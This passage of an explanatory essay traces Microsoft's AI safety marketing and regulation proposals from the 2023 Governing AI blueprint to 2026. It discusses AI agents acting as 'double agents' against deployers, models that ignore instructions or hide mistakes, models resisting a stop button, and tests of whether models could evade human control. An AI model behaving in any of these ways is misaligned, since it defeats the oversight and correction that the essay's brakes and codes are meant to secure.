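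On the main blog, Microsoft had already turned to business customers. In March 2026 it launched a "Frontier Suite" with "Intelligence + Trust" as its selling points. AI developers usually use "frontier" for the most advanced models, but Microsoft applies the word to customers. Microsoft lists a July 2026 post by Althoff that describes a move "from AI experimentation to Frontier Transformation". In the title of another post that month, Althoff promised engineering that "amplifies and protects your intelligence", which again pairs intelligence with trust.

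### Safety as something Microsoft sells

An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's because an agent can act. One with access to a company's email, for example, can send a bad answer to every client. Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, discussed this danger in *Beware of double agents*, published on the Official Microsoft Blog on 5 November 2025. He used the term "double agent" for an AI agent that ends up undermining the security of the business that deployed it. IDM's *Microsoft Security Chief Warns of AI 'Double Agent'* quoted Bell as writing, "The opportunities are huge, but so are the risks," and reported that he urged organisations to adopt strong governance for their agents.

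Bell's two principles were containment, which means limiting what an agent can reach and do, and alignment, which means keeping it to its intended purpose. Customers can do much more about containment than about alignment, and Microsoft has much more to sell them for it: tools that control access, monitor activity and enforce compliance rules. Gallot, Bell's successor, continued the theme on 27 July 2026 with "Rethinking security for the age of AI".

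This approach predates the agent posts. In March 2023, Spataro was already recommending Copilot because it inherited a customer's permissions and compliance rules. Microsoft was then using security to reassure customers about Copilot, and later made it a separate product.

There is a good case for this approach, because the risks are real and a business can reduce them without understanding how a language model works. It can give each agent only the access it needs, record what the agent does, and cut off that access when something looks wrong. Those measures limit the damage whether an outsider has hijacked the agent or the model has made a mistake. The method worked at least in part with Recall. Researchers identified a specific weakness, and Microsoft responded with encryption, a sign-in requirement and a default setting that anyone could check.

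No access control would have stopped the Bing chatbot from inventing a murder accusation, because it had permission to produce text. Nor would access control stop an agent that is allowed to update a customer database from filling it with errors. Monitoring may reveal the problem afterwards, but only the developer can retrain the model. A business deciding how much to trust an agent needs to know how often the underlying model ignores instructions or hides its mistakes, as well as who can log in to the agent.

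Microsoft also earns money from the agents and the tools for controlling them. This gives Microsoft a reason to emphasize the risks that its products address, though it doesn't make the tools bad.

### Rules for the models themselves

In September 2026 Microsoft set out how its own models should behave in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task it can't complete within the rules instead of finding a way around them.

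These requirements apply to the model, whereas Bell's containment is a requirement on the customer. They matter most for agents, because the quickest way for an agent to reach a goal may involve something it is not supposed to touch. But the code was only a draft. Microsoft was not yet using it in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also covers Microsoft's own models, while Copilot still relies on OpenAI's, so customers can't assume that the model behind Copilot follows the code, even after Microsoft finishes it.

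In October, Nadella argued that companies should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, according to *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (The Next Web, 2026). He also said that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. This is close to the safety brake that Microsoft proposed in 2023 as a legal requirement for critical infrastructure, but each company would arrange it for itself.

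Comparing a model to an insider is helpful because companies already know not to give one employee unchecked power, however talented. The comparison is weaker on deterrence, because employees who might steal data know they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and it is far from clear that anything comparable restrains a model. Nadella's stop button works only if the model doesn't resist it, which is why the code's rule on shutdown matters.

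Neither text appears among the posts listed on the Official Microsoft Blog that autumn. Gallot's October post on the blog made the same comparison for Microsoft's security customers.

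## The 2023 blueprint for governing AI and Microsoft's later positions

Microsoft published its most detailed proposals for regulating AI on 25 May 2023, three months after the troubled launch of the Bing chatbot. The blueprint, *Governing AI* (2023), covers public policy in its first half and the company's own rules in its second. In the foreword, Smith asked for a new regulator and licensing of the most advanced models. Microsoft had stopped making this request by 2025 and only partly revived it in 2026.

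### The proposals

Microsoft wanted governments to build on their existing work. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI. Microsoft promised to apply it to all its AI services. It also suggested an executive order requiring companies to attest that they followed the framework if they sold the US government AI for decisions affecting people's rights or access to services. Microsoft did not propose outside checks of these attestations.

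Its second proposal was for safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and city traffic. Microsoft compared them to the brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in New York in 1854 by cutting his own elevator's cable. Governments would decide which systems needed a brake. Microsoft suggested starting with those that run at least partly on their own, affect large networks, handle physical inputs or outputs, and could do large-scale harm. Developers would have to build in a way to disengage the system when it behaved unexpectedly, and operators would have to test it. The system would have to run in a licensed data centre, whose operator could step in if the built-in brake failed.

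Microsoft itself raised the possibility that an AI system more capable than people might get around the brake. It responded that the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found that they could not yet evade human control. That was reasonable reassurance about the models of 2023, but it doesn't show that a brake would work on a more capable model. Microsoft was relying on its third proposal, licensing, to address future models.

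The fourth proposal was about openness. Microsoft promised an annual report on its responsible AI work, and supported a public register of high-risk AI systems and labels on AI-generated video and audio. It also backed the National AI Research Resource, a planned pool of computing power for US academics. Microsoft wrote that its 2019 investment in OpenAI "originated from precisely this need" for computing power at a nonprofit. The executives' emails from that summer are about catching up with Google, though the need for computing power may have been OpenAI's reason for the deal.

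The fifth proposal, for partnerships between governments and companies, is the vaguest and contains no rule that a legislature could pass. Microsoft's examples were its $450 million of aid to Ukraine and the Christchurch Call, an agreement made after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand to keep violent attacks off the internet.

### Licences, a new agency and customer checks

The licensing proposal was by far the most ambitious. Microsoft divided AI into layers and gave the companies working at each one different duties:

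- **Applications**, the programs people use, would mostly come under existing law. A bank that may not discriminate when it grants mortgages may not do so with AI either.
- **Models** such as GPT-4 would need a licence if they were among the most capable, and a new agency would issue it.
- **Data centres** that host those models would need a licence of their own.

Sam Altman had asked Congress for model licences a week earlier, and Microsoft endorsed the call. The licences would apply only to a "small number" of very advanced models, so regulators would need a way to identify them. Microsoft suggested starting with the amount of computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to measure. It warned that this would not work for long, because more efficient methods let developers build capable models with less computing power. It therefore said regulators should move quickly to a threshold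 based on what a model can do.

A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator before a large training run. It would then assess the model for dangerous capabilities, have internal and outside experts test it, and pass several checkpoints along the way. Depending on the risk, the regulator could restrict how the developer released the model. Monitoring would continue after release.

Microsoft wanted data centres to be licensed as well, because advanced models depend on them. It described its own site in Iowa, which it had built exclusively for OpenAI with more than 10,000 of the most advanced graphics processors. To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and perhaps comply with export controls.

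Microsoft borrowed the customer checks from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify customers' identities, judge their risk and watch their transactions for signs of money laundering. Microsoft called its version KY3C, for cloud, customers and content. Developers of powerful models would make sure that their cloud was licensed. For sensitive uses, whichever company dealt directly with the customer would check the customer's identity. The public would know from labels when AI had produced a video or recording. Cloud companies might also report any use of computing power large enough to be a major training run, which would make it hard to train a powerful model in secret.

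Microsoft called these "early ideas". It gave no figure for the threshold, proposed no penalties, and did not say who would collect and keep the customers' data. It also did not discuss copyright or who should pay when a model causes harm.

### Microsoft's own governance

In the second half of the blueprint, Microsoft described the AI governance system it had been building since 2016. The company adopted six ethical principles in 2018, set up an Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and turned the principles into engineering requirements in its Responsible AI Standard, which was in its second version by 2022. Smith and Scott chaired a council of senior managers, and a committee of the board oversaw the programme.

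Microsoft said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI. In the foreword in *How Do We Best Govern AI?*, Smith described them as employees "specializing in it". Much later in the report, Microsoft said that "more than a third" did this full-time, which suggests that most had other duties too.

The most useful part of the system is the review of sensitive uses. Staff must report any project that could affect someone's legal status or life chances, risk serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A specialist team then sets extra conditions or stops the project. Microsoft gave the example of turning down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body and dashboard cameras. It did not say how many projects it had refused.

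Microsoft processed about 600 of these reviews between July 2019 and May 2023, including almost 150 in the last 11 months. The rate rose from 12 or 13 a month to about 14 in those 11 months, when Microsoft was preparing and launching Bing's chatbot and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Smith wrote that the pace of the reviews had "quickened to match the pace of AI advances", but the increase was much smaller than that implies.

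Microsoft also used Bing as its main case study. It acknowledged Bing's problems in long chats but left out the chatbot's insults and its made-up accusation of murder.

### Would licences protect Microsoft?

Critics objected that licensing would protect the companies already at the top. Kahn (2023) reported in *Microsoft*, a Fortune article published the day the blueprint came out, that unnamed critics feared "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out. In June 2023, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen similarly argued that AI executives who asked for regulation stood to profit from a government-protected cartel.

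Kahn's most specific point was that developers of open-source models can't check who their customers are, because anyone can download the models and use them for almost anything. One startup, Together, had also proposed training large models on spare computing capacity, including people's laptops, which would bypass licensed data centres. A strict regulator would probably have to ban both practices or exempt them, and an exemption would leave a large gap in regulation.

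Microsoft could also easily meet the rules it proposed. It wrote that its internal standard was already "closely aligned" with NIST's framework, and it had secure data centres and a large compliance staff. A startup would have to pay for all of these before it could apply.

In response, Altman said that OpenAI opposed regulatory capture and wanted open-source developers to thrive, but such assurances are easy to give. Microsoft's blueprint had better answers. Licences would cover only frontier models, which few small companies can afford to train. An infrastructure operator or AI developer could build and license its own data centre instead of using one owned by a cloud giant "such as Microsoft". Developers who rented could choose from several vendors.

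In February 2024 Smith announced separate commitments on competition, called the "AI Access Principles", which offered outside developers access to models and computing power on Azure and promised to let customers take their data to another cloud. These commitments don't help a developer who can't get a licence, and they could leave more developers dependent on a company that has one.

The objection is therefore strong against the customer checks, which open-source developers could not carry out, but weaker against licences for a handful of very expensive models. Evidently, not every big AI company wanted licensing, which also complicates the objection. Google was as well placed as Microsoft to meet strict rules, but according to Kahn it preferred to give existing regulators more to do and stopped short of calling for a new agency.

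### Europe in 2023, Washington in 2025

Five weeks after the blueprint, Smith presented a European version in Brussels and published it on the blog On the Issues. *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023) kept all five headings but changed the content under the third. Under that heading, Smith still wanted new rules for powerful models and duties for data-centre operators, but he no longer mentioned a new agency or model licences. Model licensing appeared near the end as one element of a voluntary code for the G7 countries, which they would then write into their own systems.

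The European version was weaker in places but stricter on public procurement. Smith suggested that public bodies buying high-risk AI could require third-party audits, whereas he had asked American suppliers only to vouch for themselves. The EU was then finishing its AI Act, which had no licensing scheme of this kind, so he was probably fitting his proposals to the Act.

In November 2024 Nadella and Smith published *AI for startups* jointly with Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, two of the people most suspicious of AI regulation. The statement called AI "the most consequential innovation we have seen in a generation". Andreessen probably would not have signed it if Microsoft had still been campaigning for licences.

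On 3 January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the White House, Microsoft's On the Issues blog published Smith's next big essay, *The golden opportunity for American AI*. He wrote that the country could not afford to slow its companies down "with heavy-handed regulations", and he asked for research funding, training in AI skills and help with exports. He presented safety mainly as a reason to buy American, arguing that US companies had built AI "more trustworthy than most products from China". He did not mention licences, a new agency or safety brakes.

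Smith didn't mention them to Congress either. The best evidence of Microsoft's lobbying in this period is his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. In *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) asked for faster permits for data centres and power lines, more trained electricians, and access to government data for training models. His main regulatory request was to loosen a January 2025 rule that capped exports of AI chips to many friendly countries, including India, Israel and Switzerland. He wanted to remove the caps but keep the rule's security standards for data centres abroad.

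Smith concentrated on growth, as one would expect at a hearing about competitiveness. But the hearing was also a chance to ask again for the agency Microsoft had asked for two years earlier, which Congress would have had to create. Security standards for data centres were the only part of the blueprint that clearly survived in the testimony. Microsoft could meet those standards, but it opposed a limit on how many chips it could install. The testimony does not show what Microsoft lobbied for in private.

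### Asking for rules again in 2026

Smith still sounded relaxed about legislation in February 2026. Hersey (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*, reported that he told a summit in India that AI companies didn't need laws to do the right thing on matters such as child safety and the future of work. This was a much more trusting view of the industry than Microsoft had taken in the blueprint, which argued that society should not leave the risks of advanced models to "good judgment and self-restraint alone". However, the two statements concerned different risks, and Smith may have meant only that companies shouldn't wait for governments.

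By July the US government had started intervening without settled rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* that officials had used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had then pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Smith told Nolan this was "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He thought the government had been right to act on a security risk at Anthropic but had only one tool for it. He wanted a light touch, but "enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done".

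Microsoft had a lot at stake. It had invested in both companies, and Smith acknowledged that foreign customers would not buy American AI unless they could count on the supply. His complaint was still fair, because the government had published no standard for deciding which models to hold back or which "trusted partners" could use them early.

In October Smith went much further in an interview for a BBC podcast. According to Constantin (2026), in *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft's Brad Smith tells the BBC*, he said that voluntary pledges were no longer enough and proposed three measures:

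- An emergency brake on any AI system that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, both at the company running the model and in the cloud beneath it.
- A legal duty to write incident reports, so that victims find out when AI agents "break loose" and get into their systems.
- Approval of frontier models by government evaluators before release, which Smith considered the most important of the three.

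Smith wanted Britain to lead because he thought its AI Security Institute was the best in the world at testing models. Leong (2026) reported in *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* that Nadella was calling for an emergency brake at about the same time.

Smith made all of these 2026 statements at an event or to journalists. Microsoft's On the Issues blog lists no post by him under "AI" between 10 June and 27 October, so a reader who relied on the company's blogs could easily have missed that Microsoft was again asking for binding rules.

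| Demand | May 2023 | June 2023, Europe | January and May 2025 | July and October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety brakes | Required by law | Required by law | Not mentioned | Yes, and for autonomous devices too |
| Licences for advanced models | Yes | Only in a voluntary G7 code | Not mentioned | Not by name; government approval before release |
| New agency | Yes | Perhaps international ones | Not mentioned | Britain's existing institute to lead |
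| Data centres | Licences and customer checks | Licences for critical infrastructure; customer checks | Security standards for exports | Emergency brakes in the cloud |
| Incident reports | Developers share information with regulator | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Legal duty to inform victims |

Of the blueprint's proposals, the safety brake has lasted best, although it disappeared in 2025, and licensing has faded most. Requiring government approval before release would have much the same effect as licensing, since developers would in effect need a licence to release a model. But Smith no longer asked for advance notice of large training runs, a new agency to run the system, or licensed data centres to enforce it. A regulator that first sees a model when it is ready for sale has less time to find problems and no authority over models that companies keep for internal use.

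In each case, Smith asked for something close to what the government he was addressing was already considering. The White House was seeking safety commitments in May 2023, and the EU was finishing its AI Act that June. The new administration wanted growth and exports in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 it was itself holding back models. His statements are therefore good evidence of what Microsoft thought was politically possible, but they are little help in predicting which rules it would push for against resistance.

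### Which proposals are now law

The EU has turned more of the blueprint into law than the United States has. Under the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, high-risk systems include AI safety components in traffic management and in water, gas and electricity supply. People overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, which is very close to a safety brake. These rules may not apply yet, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying their start from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

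The Act also covers much of the transparency proposal by requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The proposed partnerships don't need a law, and NIST's framework is still voluntary at the federal level in the United States, though the EU has its own mandatory risk-management rules.

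Licensing has made the least progress. The EU set a threshold based on computing power, as Microsoft had suggested. Developers whose models exceed it must notify the Commission, test the models and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to train or release them. In the United States, Nolan reported that a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary reviews before release and explicitly avoided licences. China comes closest to licensing, because companies there must register many public chatbots with the government before launch, but it uses the system largely to control what the chatbots say.
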